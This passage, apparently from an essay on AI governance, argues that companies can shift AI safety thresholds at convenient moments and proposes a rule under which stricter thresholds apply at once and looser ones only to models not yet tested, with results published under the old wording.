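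These rules make changes visible, but they don't stop a company from moving a threshold at a convenient moment. Anthropic, for example, revised its threshold for AI research in July. Even if the argument for the revision was reasonable, an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic would have made the same change if it had been further from the threshold.

A useful rule would let a company or government make a threshold stricter immediately, but apply a looser one only to models whose testing hadn't begun. For at least one generation of models, the company or government would also publish each model's result under the old wording. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the company would have to explain why the safeguards it had once thought necessary no longer were.
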